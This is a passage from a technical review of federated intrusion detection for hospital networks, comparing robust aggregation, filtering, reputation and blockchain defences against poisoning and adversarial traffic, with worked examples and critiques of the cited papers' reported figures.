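Their main measure of the damage is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow. It fell by about 0.02 under FGSM and 0.03 under PGD, but stayed above 0.95. As Zaro warns, AUC can remain high while detection at a realistic false-positive rate is low. In the extreme case, a detector with an AUC of 0.96 could miss every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, if 4% of benign flows scored higher than all attacks.

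In *Spectre-Fed*, Ullah, Wu and colleagues (2026) report even higher scores for a federated detector with adversarial training, 99.72% on ordinary traffic and 99.34% under FGSM. They say existing privacy and robustness methods usually reduce accuracy by 5% to 15%, while theirs reduces it by 0.01%. Here too, ε was only 0.01, and even this small change more than doubled the error rate, from 0.28% to 0.66%.

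### Tests on medical traffic

Newer work uses medical data but does not test federated learning. *M4D* (Al-Fawa'reh, Kaosar and Abu-Khalaf, 2026) presents a defence for decision-tree detectors, which suit weak devices because they need little computation. The defence links the features so that an attacker cannot easily change one alone, and it also trains the detector on blends of different records. On CICIoMT2024 and an intensive-care dataset, the detector's accuracy stayed above 90% under five kinds of attack, and the defence outperformed six others.

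This is more relevant to hospitals than results on KDD-CUP 99, but accuracy alone doesn't show how well the detector catches attacks that are rarer than floods.

*Enhancing healthcare security* (Al-Fawa'reh and Kaosar, 2026) proposes training a large "teacher" model to resist altered inputs, then having a very small "student" neural network learn from it. A medical device would run only the student. The paper reports little loss of accuracy under PGD, Carlini–Wagner and several other attacks. In a federation, a hospital's server could do the computationally heavy training, but every participant would still receive a copy of the shared model.

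### Other defences

A hospital can run a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two against PANDA. One checks whether the main detector's errors are concentrated in the timing columns. It flagged 99.7% of altered samples and only two of 39,058 unaltered ones, but it examined images in memory that still contained values no packet can have. It also caught only 28% of the altered port scans on one smart bulb.

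The second method examined traffic the researchers had saved as packets, and caught 98.6%. Most of the disguise had disappeared by then, so the main detector might also have caught much of this traffic. Both methods use only timing, and the attacker in the tests did not know about them. An attacker who knew about them could alter packet sizes instead.

Debicha and colleagues also trained a separate model to recognise disguised traffic, and it caught most of the traffic their own attack produced. But if the federation shares such a model, an insider can practise evading it too.

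An ensemble combines several models, so a disguised attack has to fool most of them at once. Zaro's results for random forests are encouraging, since a forest is an ensemble of trees. But if a federation shares all the models, an insider can test each disguise against the whole ensemble. Each hospital would be safer if it added a model that is trained only on its own traffic and never shared. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on photographs, locally trained models were much less accurate, but they lost little accuracy when an insider at another participant attacked them. If either the ensemble or the local model can raise an alarm, though, the hospital will get false alarms from both.

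Certified smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The detector adds random noise to many copies of a record, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. With two possible verdicts, noise of standard deviation σ and a share p of copies on the winning side, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice the detector has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious value.

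For the original attack flow at (1, 0.5), with σ = 0.25, about 81% of noisy copies set off the alarm, so R is 0.22. The attacker's shift of 0.2 in both features has a length of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. This is outside the guaranteed range, as any shift that fools the detector must be.

Kim and colleagues mention earlier work that applied smoothing in a federation, but the method suits network traffic poorly. Noise turns a 0-or-1 flag into a meaningless fraction, and every copy takes time to classify. FedMamba-IoMT needs 1.23 milliseconds per record on a data-centre processor, so classifying 100 copies one after another would limit the detector to about eight records per second. The guarantee also covers only small changes, and a port scan slowed a hundredfold may fall far outside it.

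## Which ways of combining updates withstand poisoning?

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that limits or discards suspicious updates. Such rules stop crude attacks in most experiments, even when 30% or 40% of participants are malicious, but they also tend to discard honest updates from unusual hospitals. Few researchers have tested them against an attacker who knows the rule. (The server also has to see each hospital's update to apply them, which secure aggregation prevents.)

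### Replacing the average

Suppose five hospitals send these updates for one parameter: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −11. Four of them nearly agree, but the plain average is −1.4, so the attacker at the fifth hospital has reversed the direction of training. Four well-known rules prevent this:

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter, the server sorts the values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. More than half of the values must be honest.
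- **Trimmed mean.** The server drops the k highest and k lowest values of each parameter and averages the other n − 2k. To be safe, k must be at least as large as the number of malicious participants, f, which somebody has to guess in advance.
- **Krum.** For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. It adopts the update with the smallest total and ignores the rest. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3 and honest updates that lie close together. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.
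- **Norm clipping.** The server shortens any update Δ that is longer than a cap c, by computing Δ × min(1, c / ‖Δ‖), and then takes the average. The cap has to suit honest updates, whose length changes during training.

With five hospitals and one attacker, Krum considers each update's two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 has a total of 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, and the attacker's has 11.9² + 12² ≈ 286. Here are the results of all the rules, first with the attacker's −11 and then with an honest hospital that sends 3.0 instead:

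| Rule | Fifth hospital sends −11 | Fifth hospital sends 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clipping at 1.5, then averaging | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The trimmed mean discards the fifth hospital's value whether it is an honest 3.0 or an attacker's −11. The median and Krum give the same result in both cases. Clipping keeps half of the honest hospital's value, but it also lets the attacker halve the shared model's progress.

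Computing time is only a minor obstacle to using these rules. In Sameera and colleagues' tests with 20 participants and a small detector, the slowest rule, Multi-Krum, took about a second per round, and the median took a few thousandths of a second.

### What happens to an unusual hospital

Suppose only two of ten hospitals have recorded spoofing, and one parameter matters only for recognising it. Those two hospitals send +1 for this parameter and the other eight send 0. The plain average is +0.2, so the shared detector slowly learns to recognise spoofing. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops two values at each end. If this happens in every round, the detector never learns to recognise spoofing. This is a serious drawback, because hospitals join a federation largely to learn from attacks that others have seen.

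Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* that the median and trimmed mean lose most of the information in the updates when data are uneven. They also note that FoolsGold can penalize honest participants whose updates are similar. FoolsGold assumes that attackers resemble each other, the opposite of Krum's assumption, so it reduces the influence of participants with similar updates. It could do this to two honest hospitals in the same chain that use the same pumps and monitors.

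Tests on network traffic show how large the losses can be. In one of Sameera and colleagues' experiments, three of 20 participants had altered 10% of their records of one class. The dataset was CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a general recording of network attacks, divided unevenly with an alpha of 0.4. The F1 scores were:

| Rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 94.2% |
| Plain average | 91.8% |
| Median | 87.6% |
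| Trimmed mean | 88.8% |
| Krum | 92.7% |

The attack lowered performance by 2.4 percentage points. Replacing the average with the median lowered it by another 4.2, so the federation would have performed better without this defence.

*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) found a similar problem with Krum on CICIoT2023. Without attackers, Krum's F1 fell from 0.88 on mildly uneven data to 0.64 on very uneven data (an alpha of 0.1), where FedAvg scored 0.74. When 40% of participants flipped labels, Krum's F1 fell further to 0.43, a slightly smaller drop than the one caused by uneven data.

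### Small federations have little margin

Each rule can cope with only so many malicious updates. For Krum, the limit follows from n ≥ 2f + 3. Bulyan, a stricter rule that combines Krum-style selection with trimming, requires n ≥ 4f + 3, as *AntiFLipper* notes. The largest numbers of malicious updates within these limits are:

| Updates per round | Median | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
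| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

These limits apply to the updates in a single round, so drawing participants at random can break them. Suppose that three of ten hospitals are malicious and the server draws six per round, as in Al-Sharo and colleagues' experiments. There are 210 possible draws:

| Malicious hospitals among the six | Possible draws | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3% |
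| 1 | 63 | 30% |
| 2 | 105 | 50% |
| 3 | 35 | 17% |

Half of the updates are malicious in one round in six, or about eight rounds in 50. If the three attackers all send −11 and the honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is −5.05, halfway between −11 and 0.9. Krum's condition fails whenever at least two of the six updates are malicious, which happens in two-thirds of rounds.

A federation of ten hospitals can avoid this problem by including all of them in every round. The malicious share then stays at 30%, which is within the limits of both the median and Krum.

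Larger federations have the same problem if the server draws few participants per round. Alkazaz simulated 100 participants and drew ten per round. If 40% of the participants are malicious, attackers should outnumber honest participants in about 15% of rounds, or 31 of 200.

Even an honest majority in every round may not be enough. When the data are no more than mildly uneven, the defence proposed by Jebreel and colleagues assumes that at least half of the participants with examples of the class under attack are honest. An attacker who controls two of the three hospitals that have seen spoofing, as in the earlier example, would violate this assumption.

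### Comparing directions

Other defences examine which way an update points. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In FedMamba-IoMT, the medical detector with its own loss-based averaging, the server computes the coordinate-wise median of the updates and rejects any update whose similarity to it is below 0.8. This corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

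If a model has two parameters and the median update is (1, 1), an update of (1.0, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.88 to the median and passes. An update of (1.0, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.77, so the server rejects it, although it moves both parameters in the same direction as the median.

Al-Sharo and colleagues tested the filter against three kinds of attack. These are the accuracies they report for Edge-IIoTset, where their system scored 99.47% without an attack:

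| Attack | Malicious share | FedAvg | FedMamba, no filter | FedMamba with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 20% | 91.45% | 93.86% | 97.62% |
| Free-riding with false losses | 20% | 94.85% | 92.15% | 97.51% |
| Scaled updates | 30% | 78.62% | – | 93.75% |

The filter clearly helped. FedAvg's 78.62% is particularly poor because a program that never raised an alarm would score 72.8%, the share of normal traffic in the dataset. The filter also stopped the free-riders that had made unfiltered FedMamba do worse than FedAvg. This worked because the filter ignores reported losses and rejects random parameters, since they point in the wrong direction.

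Some of the paper's figures conflict. According to its abstract, accuracy stayed above 95% with 30% of participants malicious, but it was 93.75% when attackers scaled their updates. For label flipping at 30%, accuracy is 95.18% in the text and 98.72% in a table. The lower figure fits better with the 97.62% reported when only 20% of participants were malicious.

The same table shows how the filter's threshold affects malicious and honest participants:

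| Minimum similarity | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 2.1% | 95.21% |
| 0.7 | 91.4% | 5.8% | 97.93% |
| 0.8 | 97.3% | 7.2% | 98.72% |
| 0.9 | 99.1% | 14.6% | 98.51% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 41.3% | 96.13% |

The last row can't be right if the filter works as described. To reach a similarity of exactly 1, an update would have to match the median's direction across all the model's parameters, so practically every honest update would fail, rather than the reported 41.3%. The other rows show a believable trade-off, in which a stricter filter catches more attackers but also rejects more honest hospitals.

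On very uneven data, with an alpha of 0.1, a threshold of 0.8 rejected 16.8% of honest updates. These could include every update from one unusual hospital, which would then contribute nothing to the detector. For example, if seven of ten hospitals are honest and six take part in each round, the honest ones send about 210 updates over 50 rounds. The filter would reject about 35 of these, more than the 30 or so that each hospital sends. Al-Sharo and colleagues don't report how the rejections were distributed among hospitals.

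Without attackers, the filter rejected at most 0.8% of honest updates. The rate probably rises under attack because malicious updates shift the median, and honest updates near the limit then fall outside the permitted angle. In a federation of ten hospitals, staff could contact one whose updates are repeatedly rejected and find out whether it has been hacked or has bought new equipment.

### Clusters and distances

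A server can also look for groups of similar updates. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, groups the participants' models by direction and keeps a group only if it contains more than half of the models. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length and adds a little random noise, which is meant to remove any remaining trace of a backdoor.

Alkazaz's system, FedSecure, is more flexible because it doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. It first discards updates that have no close neighbours, using a clustering method called DBSCAN. Then it weights each remaining update by its similarity s to their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

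weight = exp(2s) / (sum of exp(2s) over all remaining updates)

An honest hospital with a similarity of 0.5 would get about 37% of the weight of one with a similarity of 1. This treats unusual hospitals less harshly than a fixed threshold would, unless the first step has already removed them.

On very uneven data with 40% of participants flipping labels, FedSecure reached an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for Krum and 0.35 for FedProx. Without attackers, FedSecure scored 0.84 with its filtering step and 0.85 without it, so filtering seems to have done little harm. In a separate test on moderately uneven data, with 30% of participants malicious, a backdoor worked 91% of the time against FedAvg and 12% against FedSecure.

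These results call for some caution. Alkazaz reports that FedSecure reached an F1 of 0.80 after 98 rounds on very uneven data with 30% malicious participants, but another table gives 0.75 for the same conditions. Krum supposedly also reached 0.80 under these conditions, after 167 rounds, although it reached only 0.64 without an attack. The paper describes its results as averages of five runs in one place, but leaves systematic testing over several runs to future work in another.

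Two attackers who send identical updates would also pass the clustering step, because two updates that lie close together are enough to form a cluster and the published algorithm keeps every update that DBSCAN doesn't mark as an outlier. The paper's text describes a stricter version that keeps only the main cluster, which would block this attack unless the attackers form the largest group.

Anley, Genovese and colleagues, in *FLIFRA*, combine a filter at each participant with a check at the server. The participant's filter is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random again and again. Unusual records end up alone after only a few splits, and the filter removes the 1% to 5% that are easiest to isolate. The server then scores each update by its distance d from the coordinate-wise median,

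score = 1 − d / (largest d in the round)

and uses these scores to adjust a reputation that carries over from round to round.

Both parts can penalise honest hospitals. The isolation forest always removes a fixed share of records, even without an attack, and in a hospital the most unusual records may well be the rare intrusions. The server's formula always gives the most distant update a score of zero. In the example with 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and an honest 3.0, the four similar hospitals score at least 0.95 and the unusual one scores 0, as it would even if it had sent 1.2.

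### Testing updates on trusted data

If the server has some reliable, labelled traffic of its own, it doesn't have to treat the majority as correct. FLTrust uses such a dataset to train the shared model for one round, which gives a reference update Δ₀. Each participant's update Δ then receives the weight

max(0, cos(Δ, Δ₀))

and the server rescales it to the length of Δ₀ before taking the weighted average. With a reference of 1.0 in the five-hospital example, the attacker's −11 has a similarity of −1 and therefore no weight. The honest 3.0 has full weight, but the server shortens it to 1.0. Because of the rescaling, an attacker can't replace the model by exaggerating an update.

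Sameera and colleagues' system, WeiDetect, tests the models directly. The server calculates each participant's F1 on a validation dataset, fits a Weibull curve (a flexible probability distribution) to the scores and computes

F(v) = 1 − exp(−(v / λ)^β)

for each score v. It then averages the models with the highest values of F. However, F always rises with v, and λ and β are the same for every participant. Ranking the models by F therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their F1 scores. The Weibull curve changes nothing, and WeiDetect simply keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring models.

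In the team's tests on CIC-Darknet2020, attackers who altered 10% of one class's records reduced recall for that class from 76.1% to 3.6% under FedAvg. Under WeiDetect, recall was 74.6%. With 50% of that class's labels flipped, recall was 73.0% under WeiDetect and zero under every other rule the team tested.

But the team couldn't test whether a detector can tell attacks from normal traffic with either of its two datasets. CIC-Darknet2020 labels traffic by whether it uses the anonymity network Tor or a virtual private network. The version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 the team used contains eight types of attack and no normal traffic.

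Keeping a fixed number of models also discards some honest ones when nobody attacks. In Anley and colleagues' tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, WeiDetect's F1 was slightly below FedAvg's when 10% of participants were malicious (93.0% against 94.0%), but well above it at 40% (92.5% against 85.7%). Their own system, FLIFRA, scored 94.9% at 40%. On UNSW-NB15, WeiDetect scored higher than FLIFRA at 40%, with 93.3% against 92.9%, though this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Anley and colleagues nonetheless write that FLIFRA consistently outperformed all the others.

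For a hospital federation, the hardest part would be assembling trusted data that represent every member's network. If the data contain no spoofing, a model that has just learned to recognise spoofing won't score higher for it and may score lower than the others. WeiDetect could make this worse because it selects only validation records that a model already classifies correctly with more than 90% confidence, which makes the dataset a poor test of how well models detect rare or difficult attacks.

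### Asking the participants

AntiFLipper, a defence against label flipping, avoids the need for trusted data by having each participant test the current shared model on its own records. The participant reports how many records of each class it has and how many the model classified correctly. The server then compares the participant's accuracy with what its mix of classes would lead one to expect:

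residual = reported accuracy − sum over classes of (share of class × shared model's accuracy on that class)

Suppose the shared model classifies 95% of benign flows and 60% of spoofing flows correctly. A hospital with equal numbers of each should report an accuracy of (95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5%. If it does, its residual is zero, even if other hospitals report above 90% because they have hardly any spoofing.

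Now suppose an attacker at this hospital labels all the spoofing flows as benign. The hospital appears to have only benign traffic, so its expected accuracy is 95%. The model still classifies 60% of the spoofing flows as spoofing, and these now count as errors. The hospital reports an accuracy of (95% + 40%) / 2 = 67.5%, so its residual is −27.5 percentage points. As a second check, the server compares the direction of each participant's changes to the model's last layer with the median direction.

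The last layer is useful for detecting flipped labels, because correct and flipped labels push the score for the affected class in opposite directions there. LFighter, a defence by Jebreel and colleagues, therefore groups participants by their last-layer changes for the two classes that seem to be involved in the flipping.

*AntiFLipper* compares these methods on photographs in ten classes, with eight of 20 participants flipping all their labels. The data were moderately uneven, with an alpha of 1:

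| Defence | Accuracy | Attackers caught | Honest participants excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 44.2% | – | – |
| Median | 57.9% | – | – |
| FLAME | 56.9% | 42% | 17% |
| LFighter | 59.0% | 46% | 8% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.8% | 75% | 33% |
| FLTrust | 69.2% | 92% | 44% |
| AntiFLipper | 72.0% | 100% | 0% |

FLAME, LFighter and Multi-Krum caught every attacker when the data was evenly distributed, so their failures here are largely due to the uneven data. FLTrust came second in accuracy with just 100 trusted images, but it excluded almost half of the honest participants. A version of FLTrust with a fix to its rescaling reached only 57.8% accuracy.

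When data are very uneven, adjusting accuracy reports for each participant's mix of classes greatly reduces the number of honest participants excluded. At an alpha of 0.1 with no attackers, a server that relied on unadjusted reports excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest participants, while AntiFLipper, which makes the adjustment, excluded none. AntiFLipper's accuracy was still lower than that of a plain average (54.3% compared with 57.6%) because it gave the honest participants unequal weights.

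The defence can also reduce accuracy when the attack is weak. When the attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper detected every attacker but reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for plain averaging. Excluding the attackers also removed their correctly labelled data, and that loss outweighed the benefit of removing the flipped labels.

### Did the attacker know the defence?

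Most of these results come from attackers who behaved as if there were no defence:

| System | Attacks tested | Did the attackers adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| FedMamba-IoMT | Label flipping, scaled updates, free-riding | They exploited the loss weighting, but didn't try to pass the filter |
| WeiDetect | Altered records, label flipping | No |
| FedSecure | Label flipping, backdoor, random noise | No |
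| FLIFRA | Data poisoning | No |
| AntiFLipper | Label flipping | Yes, by falsifying their accuracy reports |

The attackers in *AntiFLipper* mislead the server by testing the shared model on their original labels and reporting those results, then flipping the labels for training. On moderately uneven data, the server still caught them all, mainly through the last-layer check. On very uneven data, it caught 23 of 24 attackers when they reported honestly, but only one of 24 when they sent misleading results. With the misleading results, the model's accuracy was 43.1%, no better than the 43.8% without a defence. The last-layer check failed because honest participants' updates also pointed in very different directions. *AntiFLipper* acknowledges that an attacker who also imitates the median direction might get past this check on moderately uneven data too.

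Older rules for combining updates have done badly against attacks designed for them. Fang and colleagues crafted updates that made a model trained with Krum misclassify about three-quarters of handwritten digits. Models trained with the median or trimmed mean did better, but their error rates still more than doubled.

This is possible because the median only guarantees a result within the range of the honest values. Suppose seven honest hospitals send 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 3.0, whose median is 1.0. Three attackers who send very low values reduce it to 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8. If the honest values had all been between 0.98 and 1.02, the attackers could hardly have moved the result. Uneven data therefore make attacks on the median stronger, and the median also loses information even without an attack.

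The newer filters also have weaknesses. FLIFRA's attackers fully control their participants, so they could switch off the isolation forest. They could also exploit the way the server scores distance. In the example with a median of 1.0, one attacker could send −11 as a decoy. An accomplice who sends −1 would then score 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, because −1 is only 2 from the median while the decoy is 12 away. Alkazaz acknowledges that attackers who imitate honest updates might evade FedSecure's filter.

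WeiDetect could miss a backdoor unless its validation dataset happens to contain the attacker's trigger. Sameera and colleagues didn't test model replacement either, because their attackers couldn't alter the updates.

FedMamba-IoMT's filter checks each update's direction but not its length. An honest update multiplied by 100 would pass, because its similarity to the median stays the same, and would move the shared model much too far. A server can easily prevent this by also clipping the updates.

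Even with clipping, the filter leaves an attacker some room. Let m be the median direction and h a harmful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The update

0.8 × m + 0.6 × h

also has length 1, and its similarity to m is exactly 0.8, so the filter accepts it. An attacker doesn't know m in advance but can estimate it from the shared model's last change, and would aim for a similarity slightly above 0.8 to be safe. If one of ten equally weighted hospitals sends such an update, it moves the shared model by 0.06 of an honest update's length in the harmful direction. After 50 rounds in the same direction, the total would be three times the length of an honest update, unless the other hospitals' training pulled the model back.

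The attacker could gain more influence by also reporting a very low loss, because the filter doesn't check reported losses. To prevent this, the server would have to either measure the losses itself, which again requires trusted data, or return to weights that don't depend on loss.

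## Can identity checks, reputation scores and blockchains keep attackers out?

Identity checks can stop one attacker from posing as ten hospitals, but they can't stop an intruder who has broken into a real hospital's systems. Reputation scores reduce the influence of participants that misbehave repeatedly, though an attacker can earn trust first and attack later. A blockchain can prove who sent an update and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the sender produced it honestly. Many proposals combine these tools, although they serve different purposes: identity checks control who may take part, reputation scores set how much to trust each participant, and a blockchain determines who keeps the record.

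### Who may take part?

Bensaid, Labraoui and colleagues (2024), in *SA-FLIDS*, describe a federated detector for hospitals that uses verifiable credentials. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement, such as "this gateway belongs to our hospital", that others can check with the signer's public key. The system works in four steps:

1. Each gateway and the server receive an identifier with a secret key and a public key.
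2. The hospital signs their credentials. A blockchain stores the identifiers and the format of the credentials, but no training data.
3. The gateways and the server check each other's credentials, so an impostor can't pose as either.
4. Training begins over encrypted connections, and the server combines the updates with a trimmed mean.

An attacker without credentials can't register hundreds of fake gateways (a Sybil attack). But the hospital issues the credentials, so an intruder who stole its signing key could create as many gateways as they liked.

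Bensaid and colleagues didn't attack their system, although their abstract claims "exceptional robustness against adversarial attacks". They argue from theory that the trimmed mean would limit poisoning, but they tested only ten honest gateways with evenly distributed data. Even in these conditions, the detector caught only half of the malware attacks in Edge-IIoTset.

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested an identity check under attack. Their model predicts which patients will die in hospital rather than detecting intruders, but the federation has the same structure. An outside authority, such as a licensing board, issues one credential to each hospital. They divided the records of one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, then added fake hospitals that trained on real records with flipped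 labels. In a separate test, the two largest of the ten flipped their own labels.

The table shows the AUC, here a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Ten fake hospitals | Two dishonest real hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.250 | 0.411 |
| Median | 0.186 | 0.893 |
| Identity check, then FedAvg | 0.873 | 0.411 |
| Identity check, then median | 0.893 | 0.893 |

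(The team didn't run every combination separately. The check admits all real hospitals and rejects all fake ones whatever they send, so the missing results follow from the others.)

The median alone failed against the fake hospitals because they made up half of the participants. The identity check restored the honest majority that the median requires, but it did not stop the two dishonest members, so the median was still needed to deal with them.

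FoolsGold, which gives less weight to similar updates, also withstood the ten fakes that flipped labels. But when five fakes sent random updates that differed from one another, it reduced the weight of the honest hospitals instead, because their updates were more alike. By round 26 the fakes had all of the weight, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

An identity check also helps after a hospital discovers a break-in. The authority can revoke the hospital's credential, and the system then rejects anything submitted with it. Revocation doesn't undo the damage from earlier training rounds. The check also doesn't help if an infusion pump is compromised but its gateway is not, because the gateway's credential is genuine.

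### How much should the server trust each participant?

AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, present TW-Fed, a medical detector that keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each gateway. After each round, the server calculates

new trust = 0.9 × old trust + 0.1 × σ(12 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the cosine similarity between the gateway's update and the median update, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A gateway's weight in the next average is proportional to its trust multiplied by its number of records. If s stays the same, trust gradually approaches these values:

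| Similarity s | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term trust | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

The team simulated 20 gateways with uneven data from CICIoMT2024, of which 16 took part in each of 100 rounds. The detector sorted traffic into three kinds of attack and benign traffic. With 30% of participants malicious, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, label flipping | Macro-F1, label flipping | Backdoor success |
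|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.14% | 74.96% | 91.5% |
| Krum | 92.07% | 88.54% | 21.3% |
| TW-Fed | 97.06% | 95.88% | 6.8% |

The improvement over Krum is large, but it is odd that FedAvg's accuracy fell to 61.80% when half of the participants were malicious. Benign traffic makes up 80% of the data, and the attackers relabelled attacks as benign, so a detector that learned this perfectly would miss every attack and still be 80% accurate. To fall to 61.80%, FedAvg must have flagged at least 23% of benign flows as attacks, which is the opposite of the error that the relabelling should cause. Perhaps the training became unstable.

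On a Raspberry Pi 4, a round took 3.22 seconds with TW-Fed and 3.13 with FedAvg. The real difference may be slightly larger than 0.09 seconds, because TW-Fed supposedly sent 9.7% more data in less time than FedAvg. If upload time rose in proportion to the data sent, the difference would be about 0.16 seconds, which is still minor.

Reputation should be most useful against attacks that look harmless in any single round, such as *A Little Is Enough*, which hides small shifts within the spread of honest participants' updates. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) reports that, with 20% of participants malicious, a system with long-term reputation reached 67.3% accuracy under this attack, compared with 58.4% for Krum.

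### Earning trust and then striking

An attacker can exploit a reputation system by behaving well at first, as *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns. If participants rate each other, attackers can also give one another good ratings.

Suppose ten hospitals with equal numbers of records all have a trust of 1 under TW-Fed's formula. One of them sends honest updates for 30 rounds, then sends an update designed to replace the shared model, multiplied by ten to offset the averaging. The server weights this update by the previous round's trust score, which is still 1. Like FedMamba-IoMT's filter, the formula ignores an update's length, and TW-Fed doesn't cap that length. The attacker's trust falls only after the attack has succeeded, and then to no lower than 0.9.

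Reputation works better against attacks that need many rounds. If the same hospital starts flipping labels and its score drops to zero, its trust in successive rounds is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These values add up to 10, so its total influence is the same as in ten rounds at full trust. But an attacker who misbehaves only every tenth round keeps an average trust of about 0.9.

The formula also gives high trust to updates that only partly resemble the honest ones. The filter in FedMamba-IoMT requires a similarity of 0.8, but a TW-Fed participant whose update has a similarity of 0.3 keeps a trust of 0.92, even though that update can point mostly in a harmful direction. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who imitate the median direction, or who control many participants, could get past the system. They don't describe testing it against either kind of attacker, or against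 one who waits before attacking.

A more basic weakness is that the server can't enforce the trust scores. TW-Fed hides each update behind random masks that cancel out in the sum, so the server sees only the total and a short "sketch" of each update, 1,024 numbers calculated from its 119,812 parameters. Each gateway multiplies its own update by its trust score before masking it. A malicious gateway can skip this step, or send a false update with the sketch of an honest one and keep its high trust score indefinitely. The team admits that the server can't verify the weighting and leaves a cryptographic proof to future work.

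### What happens to an honest newcomer

A hospital that joins late has no record of good behaviour. If it starts with a trust of 0 and receives a perfect score every round, its trust reaches 0.52 after seven rounds and 0.90 after 22. Its influence would be reduced for almost half of a 50-round training run.

The paper on TW-Fed doesn't give a starting value, but 0.5 would fit its results. Malicious gateways typically fell below 0.15 within 12 to 18 rounds. Falling that far from 0.5 takes 12 updates with a score near zero, or about 15 rounds if 16 of 20 gateways take part in each.

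A higher starting reputation score is fairer to newcomers but helps an expelled attacker who can rejoin under another name. Reputation scores therefore depend on an identity check that limits each hospital to one account.

Newcomers with unusual equipment have a more lasting problem. If a hospital's update is at right angles to the median because it has seen an attack that the others haven't, its trust score settles at 0.23 even if it is honest. This is less harsh than discarding the update, but the federation still learns slowly from the only hospital that has seen the attack.

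### Who keeps the record?

A blockchain is a list of records, grouped into blocks, that several computers hold in identical copies. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, which is a short code computed from that block's contents. If someone rewrites an old record, the block's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and comparison with the other copies shows the change. Many blockchains can also run "smart contracts", programs that accept or reject new records according to fixed rules.

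In *FIDChain*, an early medical design by Ashraf, Areed and colleagues (2022), each gateway signs its locally trained model and writes it to a private blockchain. A smart contract checks the signature. A cloud server then reads the models, takes a weighted average and publishes the result on the chain.

The paper says this prevents poisoning, but the team did not run any attacks. The claim makes more sense because the paper describes poisoning as "some kind of man-in-the-middle attack", in which someone alters the models on their way to the server. Signatures do protect against that. But if an intruder at a member hospital signs a false update, the signature is valid, the blockchain stores the update unchanged, and the server averages it with the rest.

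FIDChain's reported accuracy of 99.99% is also less impressive than it looks, because its detector raised a false alarm on 11.11% of benign traffic when it used all the data columns.

PenTiDef, by Phan and colleagues, also checks the updates themselves. Participants store their updates outside the blockchain, which records a hash of each update and details such as the sender's certificate and trust score. A smart contract compares each model's second-to-last layer with that of the shared model, sorts the participants into two groups by similarity and averages only the larger group's models.

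This raised the score from 0.41 to 0.93 on CIC-IDS2018 and from 0.37 to 0.88 on Edge-IIoTset when 40% of participants flipped labels and the data were uneven. A second table, apparently for the same network and conditions, gives 0.93 instead of 0.88. According to the abstract, PenTiDef consistently outperforms two earlier defences, but one of them, FLARE, scored higher under an attack aimed at Krum (0.92, compared with 0.89 for PenTiDef).

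The grouping is what stops the poisoning here, and an ordinary server could do it too. It can also exclude honest participants, because the algorithm always forms two groups and discards the smaller one, even if nobody is attacking. If three of ten honest hospitals have unusual devices, it may exclude all three.

### What the ledger costs

The measured delays are small compared with training, except on a public blockchain:

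| System | Type of blockchain | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| FIDChain | Private | About 2 seconds (3%) per pass through the data |
| PenTiDef | Private, six nodes | 0.11–0.22 seconds per record on average, 2.1 at most |
| Tertulino and colleagues' system | One local node | 0.05 seconds per record |
| | Arbitrum, public test network | 1.2 seconds per record |
| | Ethereum, public test network | 10.6 seconds per record |

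PenTiDef's benchmark includes figures for storing a record but doesn't list the smart contract's comparison of models as a separate operation. The team describes its test environment as a single computer, so the delay between real hospitals could be longer.

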